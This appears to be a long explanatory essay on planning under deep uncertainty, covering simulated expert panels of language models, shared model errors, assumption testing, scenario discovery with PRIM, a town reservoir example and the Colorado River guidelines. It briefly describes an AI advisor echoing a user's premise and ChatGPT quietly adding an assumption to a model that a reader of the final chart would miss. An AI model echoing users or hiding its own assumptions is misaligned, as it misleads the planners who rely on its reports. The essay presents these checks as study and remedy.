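A program used these scores to simulate 10,000 pathways to 2050, varying the scores at random to test how well the results held up. The same model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and households, who chose one pathway from a shortlist of four. Finally, it played three modelers, who turned that pathway into figures such as carbon prices.

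Fifteen factors with three states each give 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. None of them includes a factor that the panel never named, and random changes to the scores can't add one. The instructions told the experts to be argumentative but also required them to agree on one answer to each item. Ross and Ross kept the full transcript, more than 250,000 words, so a reader can trace any assumption to the discussion that produced it. They did not compare the panel with a human one, so it is unclear whether the five simulated experts really hold five different views.

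Forecasting studies suggest that the views would be very similar. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters while playing 2,368 different specialists. The median forecasts were about as accurate as those of the human panel. But the simulated forecasts of the following year's inflation varied much less, with a typical standard deviation of 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.243 among the humans. Removing the descriptions of the specialists made no measurable difference to accuracy.

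Using different models adds more variety to a panel's answers than using different characters. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. An advisor that uses such a panel should therefore save the first-round answers, because most of the disagreement between characters disappears after that round.

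### How alike different models are

Researchers disagree about how much variety asking several models provides. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models, where identical answers score 1.

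Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent had similarity scores above 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so this overlap doesn't explain all of their similarity. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests, which are needed to tell whether the models are unusually alike.

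Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of the models' 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river. The rest were a range of rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. This is encouraging for an advisor, which can ask for unusual answers as well as the first one.

Shared mistakes matter more for planning than shared phrasing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one large collection of test results and 60 percent on another. These rates were about double the baselines or higher. More accurate models shared more errors, so switching to better models may not make their mistakes more independent.

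Models also tend to favor the same strategies. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had leading models choose between opposing business strategies. The models mostly chose long-term over short-term strategies and standing out over competing as a commodity, whatever the company's circumstances. Each preference contains an assumption, and advice to invest for the long term, for instance, assumes that the company has enough cash to last until the investment pays off.

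A reader is unlikely to notice this sameness in a single answer. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts couldn't tell machine-written scenarios from human ones, even though GPT-4's scenarios had the least varied vocabulary.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose five models each miss 30 percent of a plan's assumptions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given assumption is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Now suppose 20 percent of the assumptions are of a kind that every model misses, and each model independently misses 12.5 percent of the rest. Each model still misses 30 percent, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But together the five now miss just over 20 percent, and adding fifty more models would barely lower that share.

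The lists also agree more in the second case. An assumption on one model's list has an 87.5 percent chance of being on another's, compared with 70 percent when the misses are independent. A planner who took agreement as a sign of completeness would trust the worse set of lists more.

Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both gave medians of about 65 millimeters, while the specialists' median was 120. The specialists' estimates may have been too high, since GPT-5.1's estimates fell further when it received more recent observations. Still, a coastal planner who consulted only the two models would not have known that specialists had given a much higher estimate.

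### Three checks and what they cost

In the first check, the advisor lists its own assumptions separately from the plan's and marks each as added by the advisor or accepted from the user. AssumptionMiner's results and the ransomware error are the best evidence for this check. It needs little computing, roughly one more request to the model per draft. The greater demand is on the reader's attention. Wu's two developers each spent about four hours reviewing 111 assumptions, about two minutes on each. Wu did not test whether such lists lead to better decisions.

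The advisor should also rerun its analysis with the user's premise reversed, in a new conversation so that its earlier answer does not influence the result. In each run, it should assess how well the evidence supports the premise and which plan to choose. The two assessments of the evidence should be compatible. If the advisor finds it likely in one run that the flow will fall by no more than 10 percent, and likely in the other that it will fall by more, it is echoing the user. If the two runs lead to different plans, the choice depends on the premise.

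The evidence for this check is mostly indirect. Statisticians already use multiverse analysis, which *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes as systematically varying the choices in an analysis and reporting how the conclusion changes. Reversal will not catch every error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an internally consistent error, there is no contradiction to find.

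Reversing assumptions also takes many runs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI agents can reach different conclusions from the same data, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. With five runs on each of two models, the original premises take ten runs and each reversal takes ten more. Reversing each of the six assumptions in the town's reservoir plan would take 70 runs in total, and reversing every pair as well would add 150. It makes sense to start with the premises the user supplied, and to reverse pairs only where two assumptions could plausibly fail together.

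For the last check, people write their own list before they see the advisor's. There appears to be no published test of whether this finds more assumptions than reviewing the advisor's list. The main argument for it is anchoring, the pull of whatever idea comes first, which *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) names as a weakness of scenario workshops. People also seem to notice different things than models do. On the reading task in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with human readers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with six computer security professionals and found that the models' answers varied less and stayed closer to the middle of the scale, though six people is a very small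 sample.

A full Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, but this check needs only about an hour from a few people who know the place and write separately. Their lists will have gaps too. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

Where a decision justifies more effort, a program can search for futures that neither people nor language models would think of first. Polyscene takes an analyst's description of the actors and the events that could occur, then works out every outcome that a set number of events can produce, without ranking any as more likely. Starting from relations among six countries in January 2021, its scenarios included all three wars that broke out among them over the next five years. Polyscene appeared after those wars, so this is weaker evidence than a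 forecast would be. The program also can't produce an event that the analyst left out.

### The town's advisor checks itself

Suppose the AI advisor recommends the desalination plant, then rereads its draft and finds that it assumed the plant would supply its full 30 units every year. If breakdowns reduced this to an average of 24, the river would have to supply 86 units to meet a demand of 110. Since 86 / 105 = 0.819, the plan would fail once the river's flow fell by more than 18.1 percent, instead of 23.8 percent. If the hydrologist who expects a fall of 18 percent is right, the plan would barely meet demand.

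Next the advisor reverses the council's premise and tests a fall of 15 percent, under which only the desalination plan works. Both plans work under the council's premise, so the argument for choosing the desalination plan depends on doubting that premise.

Before seeing any of this, a retired waterworks manager has written down an assumption that is in neither the plan nor the advisor's list, which is that no town upstream will start taking more water. Water taken upstream would reduce the flow, as a drier climate would. If a drier climate reduces the flow by the 10 percent that the council allows for, the reservoir has a margin of only 2.7 percentage points left.

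## Working out which assumptions matter most

Planners can't watch every assumption on a long list and prepare for its failure, so they narrow the list with two tests. They first ask whether they would change the plan if an assumption were false. If they would, the assumption is load-bearing, and they then ask which plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. They can apply both tests by reasoning, or build a simple model and have a computer search for the conditions in which the plan fails.

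### Testing one assumption at a time

The town's plan mentions a regional water authority, so it assumes the authority will continue to exist. A merger could easily end it before 2050, but the town would need just as much water afterward and the council would build the same reservoir, so this assumption is not load-bearing. The assumption that the farmers will sell their land is load-bearing, because if they refuse, there is nowhere to put the larger reservoir.

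Assumptions about quantities are harder to negate, because they can be false by a little or a lot. The council assumes that the river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent. A fall of 11 percent would make this assumption false but do no harm, since at 10 percent growth the reservoir copes with a fall of up to 12.7 percent. A fall of 15 percent would make the plan fail. For any such assumption, an AI advisor should therefore report the value at which the plan fails.

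The second test needs an end date because, as Dewar and colleagues point out, something could break any assumption over a long enough period. RAND used a period of 15 to 20 years when it examined Force XXI, the Army's concept for the early 21st century. The event that would break the assumption must also be a change from today and have some bearing on the organization. That bearing is easy to misjudge. Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, decided it was a curiosity with little to do with their trade, and lost much of the market to Japanese firms.

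Planners should record every way they can find that an assumption could fail. The US Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways this assumption could have failed: the threat could disappear, an enemy could overrun Europe, the Europeans could ask the Army to leave, American voters could force a withdrawal, or the United States could disband its army. The threat did disappear, though nobody would have picked that as the most likely of the five.

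Experts asked what could happen tend to say what they think will happen. For Army 21, the RAND team tried to prevent this with an unusual version of the Delphi method. Participants had to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army now did. Each question pointed to a change that the participant considered possible and important. For example, someone who asks whether there have been breakthroughs in weapons technology is worried about the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons will be effective.

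Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished all three rounds. All were at RAND, and almost half were serving officers, so the range of views was limited. Dewar and colleagues had no systematic procedure for matching events to assumptions, so this took place in discussion sessions. A language model could make this step more thorough by checking every event against every assumption. It can also play the sleeper, though the planners should collect questions from people too, preferably including some outsiders. Dewar and colleagues thought knowing the organization was crucial for listing its assumptions but could make it harder to imagine what might change.

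Here is how the two tests might come out for the reservoir plan:

| Assumption | If it is false | An event that could break it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will grow by 10 percent | The reservoir may be too small | A large employer moves to the town |
| The river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent | The reservoir may be too small | The climate dries, or a town upstream takes more water |
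| The town will keep its right to fill the reservoir | Part of the reservoir stays empty | A new law reserves more water for fish |
| The present supply will be enough until 2035 | The town needs a stopgap | A run of dry years begins early |
| Customers will buy enough water at the new price | The town must find other money | Households respond to the price by using less |
| The farmers will sell their land | The town cannot build the reservoir | One family refuses |

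All six assumptions pass both tests. If such a list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking by risk, roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails. Ranking can mislead planners, who might have cut the end of the threat in Europe from such a list because it seemed too unlikely.

Testing assumptions one at a time can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose demand grows by 20 percent instead of 10 and the river's flow stays the same. The reservoir supplies 126 units against a demand of 120, so the plan works. It also works if demand grows by 10 percent and the flow falls by 10 percent, with 113.4 units against 110. But if demand grows by 20 percent and the flow falls by 10 percent, the town is 6.6 units short. A person can find such combinations by hand when two quantities are uncertain, but needs a computer when there are ten.

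### Running the plan through many futures

A crude model can be good enough for exploratory modeling if it gets the main relationships right. Most people expect a model to predict, but exploratory modeling requires less. It doesn't need what Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls a consolidative model, which combines everything known about a system into one package that, once validated, can stand in for the real world.

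The town's model consists of the formulas for demand and yield. Suppose the AI advisor tries five changes in the river's flow, from a fall of 30 percent to a rise of 10, and four rates of growth in demand. This makes 5 × 4 = 20 futures. The table shows which plans meet demand in each:

| Change in flow | No growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30% | B only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
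| −20% | Both | B only | Neither | Neither |
| −10% | Both | Both | B only | Neither |
| 0% | Both | Both | Both | B only |
| +10% | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Plan A, the reservoir, meets demand in 10 of the 20 futures (50 percent), and Plan B, the desalination plant, in 14 (70 percent). As with the Inland Empire agency's 200 futures, these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which futures the advisor includes. If the advisor had left out the wettest row because no hydrologist expects the river to rise, Plan A would meet demand in 6 of 16 futures, or 38 percent, even though nothing about the river or the reservoir had changed.

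Real analyses, such as the one planners did for the Colorado River, use far more futures. They usually draw the combinations at random instead of laying them out in a grid. Even then, the model can be simple. Lempert describes a test of a 2016 transport plan for California's Sacramento region. The plan aimed to improve mobility and equity while cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The analysts fitted a simple model to the regional agency's travel model, then ran the simple model through many futures.

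Counting successes treats a shortage of one unit the same as a shortage of forty. Regret takes the size of a failure into account. It is the difference between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done in the same future:

Regret of a plan in a future = cost of that plan − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

Suppose desalination costs $10 million more than the reservoir, and each unit of water the town lacks in 2050 costs it $1 million. If the flow stays the same and demand grows by 10 percent, both plans supply enough, so the extra $10 million spent on desalination is wasted, and that is the plan's regret. If the flow falls by 30 percent and demand grows by 30 percent, the town is 41.8 units short with the reservoir and 26.5 short with desalination. Including the extra $10 million for desalination, the costs are $41.8 million and $36.5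 million, so the reservoir's regret is $5.3 million.

Regret can also help people who want different things find a compromise. Lempert gives the example of a town beside an unspoiled lake, where development would bring pollution as well as prosperity. The analysts found good policies for each of three outlooks, then measured how far each policy fell short by the standards of the other two. This let them search for policies that all three groups might tolerate.

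### Searching for the conditions that mark the failures

A table with thousands of entries is no use to a council. Scenario discovery reduces it to a statement such as "the reservoir fails if the river's flow falls by 20 percent or more." A good statement has high coverage and high density:

Coverage = failures that meet the condition / all failures

Density = failures that meet the condition / all futures that meet the condition

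The river's flow falls by 20 percent or more in 8 of the 20 futures, and the reservoir fails in 7 of those 8. It fails in 10 futures in all, so coverage is 7/10, or 70 percent, and density is 7/8, or 88 percent. If the threshold is 10 percent instead, 12 futures meet it and the reservoir fails in 9 of them, so coverage rises to 90 percent and density falls to 75 percent. The documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport models, compares this trade-off to the one between false alarms and missed cases. Low density means many false alarms, and low coverage means many missed failures.

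The usual way to find such conditions is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. "Patient" refers to its habit of cutting away a little at a time. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, and ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the steps:

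1. The program draws a box around all the futures.
2. It lists the slices it could cut off. For a quantity such as the river's flow, these are a slice with the highest values and a slice with the lowest. For a category, such as which party runs the county, each category is a slice.
3. It cuts off the slice whose removal does most to raise the density of failures in what remains.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, keeping a record of each smaller box.
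5. It tries adding slices back, in case an earlier cut went too far.
6. The analyst looks through the record and chooses a box.

In the town's case, the first box holds 20 futures, 10 of them failures, a density of 50 percent. Cutting off the wettest row removes four futures and no failures, which raises the density to 63 percent, more than any other cut would. Two options tie for the second cut, since removing either the futures with unchanged flow or those with no growth in demand would leave 9 failures among 12 futures. Suppose the program removes the futures with unchanged flow, which leaves "flow falls by 10 percent or more."

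The third cut uses the other variable, demand, to remove the futures without growth. That leaves 9 futures, 8 of them failures, so coverage is 80 percent and density is 89 percent. The box is now "flow falls by 10 percent or more and demand grows by 10 percent or more." It beats "flow falls by 20 percent or more" on both measures, but it has two conditions instead of one. Analysts call this third consideration interpretability and usually measure it by counting conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that an analysis should end with at most three or four boxes, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

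The program can't determine how much coverage is worth giving up for density. TMIP-EMAT selects the densest box by default, and an AI advisor that accepts such a default may report a scenario that leaves out many of the cases where a policy fails. EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows this with data from a study of American energy policy. The policy aimed to get a quarter of the country's electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and the analysts wanted to know when it would cost too much. It did in 89 of 882 runs. PRIM found a box with perfect density, since the policy was too expensive in all 45 of its runs. But the box missed nearly half of the expensive runs and took six conditions to describe.

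An advisor should therefore show a few boxes from different points in the record. In the reservoir example, a council deciding whether to worry at all might prefer the 10 percent condition, which misses only one failure, while a council deciding when to spend money might prefer the 20 percent condition, which raises only one false alarm.

### Failures that don't fit in a box

PRIM describes failures badly when they do not line up with the variables in the model. The reservoir fails when 126 × (1 + c) is less than 100 × (1 + g), so the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line on a chart of flow against growth. PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so any box will include some successes or miss some failures. One remedy is to rotate the data before looking for boxes, but the resulting conditions mix several variables and are hard to explain. Ter Horst and colleagues tested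 another method, which makes slanting cuts, but it did no better than the established ones.

The town's case has a simpler solution. Dividing both sides of the inequality by 126 and by (1 + g) shows that the reservoir fails whenever (1 + c) / (1 + g) is below 0.794, which means the river's flow per unit of demand has dropped by more than 20.6 percent from today's level. This condition has perfect coverage and density. An AI advisor can use the meanings of the variables to propose combinations like this ratio, then have the program check whether they separate failures from successes better than a box does.

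Categories cause a different problem. Removing a category can raise the density more than removing a thin slice of a quantity, simply because the category may contain many more runs. In an example by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest, the simplest version of PRIM removes a whole category and loses five runs of interest with it. Dividing the gain in density by the number of runs removed corrects this. An advisor should check which version of PRIM it is using whenever the model includes yes-or-no uncertainties.

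Some analysts use classification trees instead, which repeatedly split the data in two. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often achieve better coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. A tree can make so many splits that few people could follow the result.

### Two applications to climate policy

Economists have long argued over whether governments should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidize new technology. In *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (2000), Robalino and Lempert simulated how people and firms with different needs adopt cleaner technology, and compared a tax alone with a tax plus subsidies. The combination did better when early adoption benefited society well beyond the adopters themselves. This could happen if a technology became cheaper as more people used it, or if hesitant buyers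 learned from earlier ones. Anyone with even modest expectations of such benefits, or of serious climate damage, had reason to consider subsidies.

The load-bearing assumption behind using the tax alone was therefore that early adopters create little benefit for others. People who disagree about subsidies can look for evidence of whether this is true.

The Sacramento test produced a similar short list. The factors that best predicted whether the region met its goals in a given future were the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth. A regional agency has little control over fuel efficiency but can at least track it.

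### Having a language model build the model

All of this depends on having a model, and many towns have nobody who can build one. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could turn a description in ordinary language into a working program. In their four-step procedure, the language model first lists the components, including the decisions, objectives and deeply uncertain quantities. It then describes the problem from different parties' viewpoints, combines these descriptions into one model, and writes the model in Python. People check each step's result and ask for corrections before going on.

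One test case was the lake problem, a standard exercise in which a town gains from activities that pollute a lake. The pollution X changes from one year to the next as follows:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − b × Xₜ + εₜ

Here aₜ is the pollution the town adds in year t and εₜ is the pollution that arrives naturally. The lake removes a share b of its pollution each year, but also recycles some from its bed, at a rate that depends on q. Above a critical level of pollution, recycling outpaces removal and the lake cannot recover by itself.

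ChatGPT at first treated the critical level as a constant. But it is the level at which recycling equals removal, so it depends on b and q, which are both deeply uncertain. If q is 2, the critical level is 0.54 when b is 0.42 but only 0.33 when b is 0.3. An analysis that held it at 0.54 would count many ruined lakes as healthy. ChatGPT had added this assumption itself, and anyone who looked only at the final chart would have missed it.

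The lake program needed an average of 3.6 corrections over four runs, most of them to the Python code. In the run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, the program looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants, used a poor method to find the critical level, and got the distribution of natural pollution wrong. After the corrections it matched the standard version of the lake problem, apart from random variation.

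The other case was a wind power producer bidding in an electricity market. The program needed 2.8 corrections on average when the description was complete, and 6.1 when it was brief and closer to what a council might write. From the brief description, ChatGPT initially identified none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities, which described how competitors would set their prices. Pei and colleagues had to supply the missing details.

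Pei and colleagues already knew what the right model looked like, which a council would not. The standard lake model is public, so ChatGPT may have learned it in training. The test also did not compare the procedure with people building a model unaided, so it can't show how much time the procedure saves. Models have improved considerably since ChatGPT 5.2, and a current one would probably make fewer coding errors. *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the test, in which ChatGPT-5 performed slightly better than other common models.

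Some of the corrections may have removed something useful. In the market case, ChatGPT suggested that quantities described as constant might change over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this because it did not match their description. They also avoided a slower version of ChatGPT that reasons for longer, partly because it kept adding components nobody had mentioned. These additions are errors when the goal is to reproduce a known model, but they are worth keeping when the goal is to find assumptions, in a separate list that the planners can accept or reject.

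*LAMDA*, a method published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, has a language model draft an influence diagram. The diagram charts the decision, the uncertain events and the things people value, with arrows showing which affects which. The method checks the draft for faults and has the model redo the faulty parts. On a new collection of typical decision problems, it led to better decisions than asking a language model directly or telling it to reason step by step. It can also combine opinions from several sources into one diagram. Its developers applied it to discussions among disease control experts about an imaginary pandemic.

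The problems in that collection involve risk, where probabilities are available, so the results may not carry over to deep uncertainty. An influence diagram is still a good first draft for a council, because people who can't read Python can see that no arrow runs from the price of water to demand and can object to the omission.

Both methods separate setting up a problem from solving it, and other evidence supports doing so. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking language models directly for decisions under uncertainty can give poor results, especially as problems become more complex. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has models reason over explicit actions and constraints because models otherwise often justify a decision after making it. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a program for exploring arguments, a language model translates a user's plain-English assumption into a formal statement. The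 user sees the exact statement, and a separate program works out what follows from it.

An AI advisor can do the same for the town. It writes the formulas, shows them to the council with a sentence explaining each, and leaves the arithmetic to the program. It should also test the program on cases with known answers, because a program can run without crashing and still be wrong. For example, at 10 percent growth, the reservoir should work if the river's flow falls by 12 percent and fail if it falls by 13. The advisor should also check that less water in the river never increases a plan's yield.

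### When measures of robustness disagree

There are several ways to measure robustness, and they can favor different plans. The town's 20 futures and the invented costs give the following results. The cost of the reservoir itself is left out because it adds the same amount to both plans:

| Measure | Plan A, reservoir | Plan B, desalination | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the plan meets demand | 10 | 14 | B |
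| Cost in the worst future | $41.8 million | $36.5 million | B |
| Average cost over the 20 futures | $9.60 million | $13.85 million | A |
| Largest regret | $5.3 million | $10 million | A |

A critic could say that "robust" therefore means whatever the analyst wants it to mean. An analyst could correctly report the largest regret to favor the reservoir, or the worst future to favor desalination.

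The measures rank the plans differently because they reflect different attitudes to failure. The worst future matters most to a town that could not survive a severe shortage. Regret suits a council that expects voters to compare its decision with the alternative. The average is hard to defend under deep uncertainty, because giving every future equal weight amounts to calling them equally likely. A council should choose between these attitudes before it sees which plan each one would put first.

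The advisor can also work out how much the disagreement matters. Desalination reduces the shortage by at most 15.3 units, which is worth $15.3 million here. If desalination costs less than $7.65 million extra, it is better on both measures, the worst future and the largest regret. If it costs more than $15.3 million extra, the reservoir is better on both. The choice between the measures matters only for prices in between, so a firm quotation from a builder may settle the council's decision.

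### Assumptions left out of the model

The program can find only failures that the model can produce. The town's model contains two of the six assumptions, the growth in demand and the flow of the river, so the advisor will never discover that the farmers might refuse to sell, however many futures it runs. The result may even make matters worse, because a council that has seen a thorough analysis of the river may think the whole plan has been tested.

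Defenders of scenario discovery can answer that other methods leave out more. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that many scenario exercises reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few main drivers before working out any consequences, and so lose surprising combinations. Scenario discovery explores all the listed uncertainties first and narrows them down afterward. This is an advantage, but only for uncertainties that somebody has listed.

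A better answer is to use the reasoning tests to check the model. For each assumption that passed both tests, the advisor marks whether the model can represent that assumption failing. Where it can't, a crude addition is often enough. For example, if the farmers refuse to sell, the town keeps its present supply, which yields 105 × (1 + c). The advisor can add the farmers' refusal as a yes-or-no uncertainty and run the 20 futures again.

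With the farmers' land, Plan A meets demand in 10 of the 20 futures. Without it, the plan meets demand in only three: two in which demand does not grow and the flow holds steady or rises, and one in which demand and flow both rise by 10 percent. The council could learn more about its plan by talking to the farmers than by commissioning another study of the river. Some assumptions, such as whether voters will accept higher bills, may be too hard to express even as a crude formula. The advisor should list these beside the results as untested, with the event that could break each one.

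## Water planning: the Colorado River

The managers of the Colorado River long assumed that it would keep flowing much as it had in the past. About 40 million people in the southwestern United States and Mexico depend on the river, which irrigates nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the same amount to the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year. An acre-foot would cover a football field about a foot deep.

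The river has not carried that much. Hydrologists measure its supply by the natural flow at Lees Ferry, Arizona, which is the water that would pass that point if nobody upstream stored or used any. According to *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, natural flow averaged 14.6 maf a year over 1906–2024 but only 12.4 maf over 2000–2024, 15 percent less.

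A fall that large would make the town's reservoir plan fail, but not its desalination plan. An AI advisor should therefore ask which years any "average flow" covers, and test the plan again using flows from only the last few decades.

Water stored in Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam, has hidden the shortfall for years. The lakes fall when people take more water than the river brings. If Lake Powell drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, and water can leave the lake only through outlets that may not be reliable in long use. Hoover Dam stops generating electricity if Lake Mead drops below 950 feet.

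### The warning in 2012

In 2010 Reclamation and the seven states began the Colorado River Basin Study, which looked 50 years ahead. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (RAND, 2013) describes how RAND researchers used robust decision making in that study to find the system's vulnerabilities and compare packages of remedies. The researchers combined river flows from historical records, tree rings and climate models with six projections of demand and two operating policies to produce 23,508 futures.

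The analysts counted the Lower Basin as failing if Lake Mead dropped below 1,000 feet. Under the rules of the time, this was likely if the long-term flow at Lees Ferry averaged less than 15 million acre-feet (maf) a year and the flow during some eight-year drought averaged less than 13 maf a year. They named this combination "Low Historical Supply" because the river had already produced such flows.

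Both conditions soon occurred. Even the full record since 1906 now averages less than 15 maf. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU (Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty) Overview and Approach* (2026) reports an average of 11.8 maf from 2012 to 2021, the worst ten-year drought on record. By August 2026 the two lakes together held 12.5 maf, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

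The thresholds described what would happen if nobody changed the rules, but the states changed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* lists agreements in 2003, 2007, 2019 and 2024 that, among other things, reduced water use. In the 2024 agreement, the Lower Basin states promised to save 3.0 maf between 2023 and 2026, and the federal government paid for much of it. The lakes would presumably have fallen further without these savings.

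RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) reported that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater consistently helped. In futures with declining flow, the two most protective packages cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year, and in many futures even these were not enough. The planners had found the load-bearing assumption in good time, and the basin went ahead with the remedies they were least likely to regret, but these were too small and the lakes kept falling.

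### Five plans and 1,200 futures

Most of the rules for the two lakes were due to expire in 2026. US law requires federal agencies to compare the environmental effects of their options before a major decision, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation published a draft comparison, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead*. The draft did not assign probabilities to future flows. Hydrologists expect a drier river but cannot agree on how much drier or how soon. Reclamation also concluded that its earlier probability forecasts had failed to convey the real risks and had contributed to too little protection against the drought.

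The draft compared five plans, which it called alternatives:

- No Action would return to yearly decisions much like those made before 2007. The law requires this comparison.
- Basic Coordination contains what the government could do without any new agreement among water users.
- Enhanced Coordination draws on ideas from Native American tribes and federal agencies. It ties cuts to the combined storage in both lakes.
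- Maximum Operational Flexibility came from a group of conservation organizations and allows the largest cuts.
- Supply Driven uses ideas from the states. Each year Lake Powell would release 65 percent of the average natural flow of the previous three years.

To test the plans, Reclamation needed many possible versions of the river's future. It took 400 sequences of yearly flows from five sources:

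| Source | What it represents | Sequences used |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | The recent past, 1988–2023, repeated from different starting years | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate models under two levels of greenhouse gas emissions | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | A long decline with larger swings between wet and dry years | 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | A severe drought of 1576–1600, reconstructed from tree rings | 50 |
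| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Flows from older climate models, in wet and dry patterns from tree rings | 150 |

The first three sets were included in full. From the other two, a program repeatedly picked the sequence least like those it already had, comparing measures such as the driest five years and the wettest single year. This was meant to leave few gaps in the range of futures the plans would face.

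Nobody knew how full the lakes would be when the new rules began, so the Bureau of Reclamation ran each of the 400 sequences from low, middle and high starting levels, taken from its November 2024 projections for the end of 2026. This produced 1,200 futures. A computer model of the river calculated lake levels and deliveries under each plan through 2060, and other models used the results to estimate effects on fish, electricity and dust.

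### What the runs showed

Reclamation measured robustness as the share of futures in which a plan meets a stated goal. It used 3,500 feet for Lake Powell and 975 feet for Lake Mead, to leave a margin above the critical levels. It then searched for the river flow that best separated success from failure. The last two columns give the average natural flow over 2027–2046 at or below which each lake is likely to miss its goal at least once in those 20 years:

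| Plan | Largest Lower Basin cut (maf a year) | Powell always above 3,500 feet | Mead always above 975 feet | Powell at risk at or below (maf a year) | Mead at risk at or below (maf a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 20% | 25% | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25% | 58% | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82% | 75% | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% | 79% | 9.0 | 10.2 |
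| Supply Driven, cuts by priority | 2.1 | 24% | 71% | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 24% | 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 |

Supply Driven appears twice because Reclamation modeled two ways of sharing the cuts. One is by priority, where the holders of newer water rights lose water first, and the other is in proportion to users' shares. All the cuts include an assumed reduction for Mexico.

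The flow thresholds are more useful than the percentages because readers can compare them with the river's flow without having to agree on a probability. Natural flow averaged 12.7 maf over the 20 years to 2025. If the average is the same over the next 20 years, Lake Powell will probably drop below 3,500 feet at some point under No Action, Basic Coordination and Supply Driven, but not under the other two plans. Lake Mead would be at risk only under No Action.

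If the lakes start low, the Basic Coordination and Supply Driven plans put Lake Powell at risk within five years when natural flow averages 11.3 million acre-feet (maf) a year or less. The threshold is 8.6 maf for Enhanced Coordination and 8.2 maf for Maximum Operational Flexibility. Natural flow averaged 11.1 maf over the five years to 2025, which is below the threshold for the first two plans.

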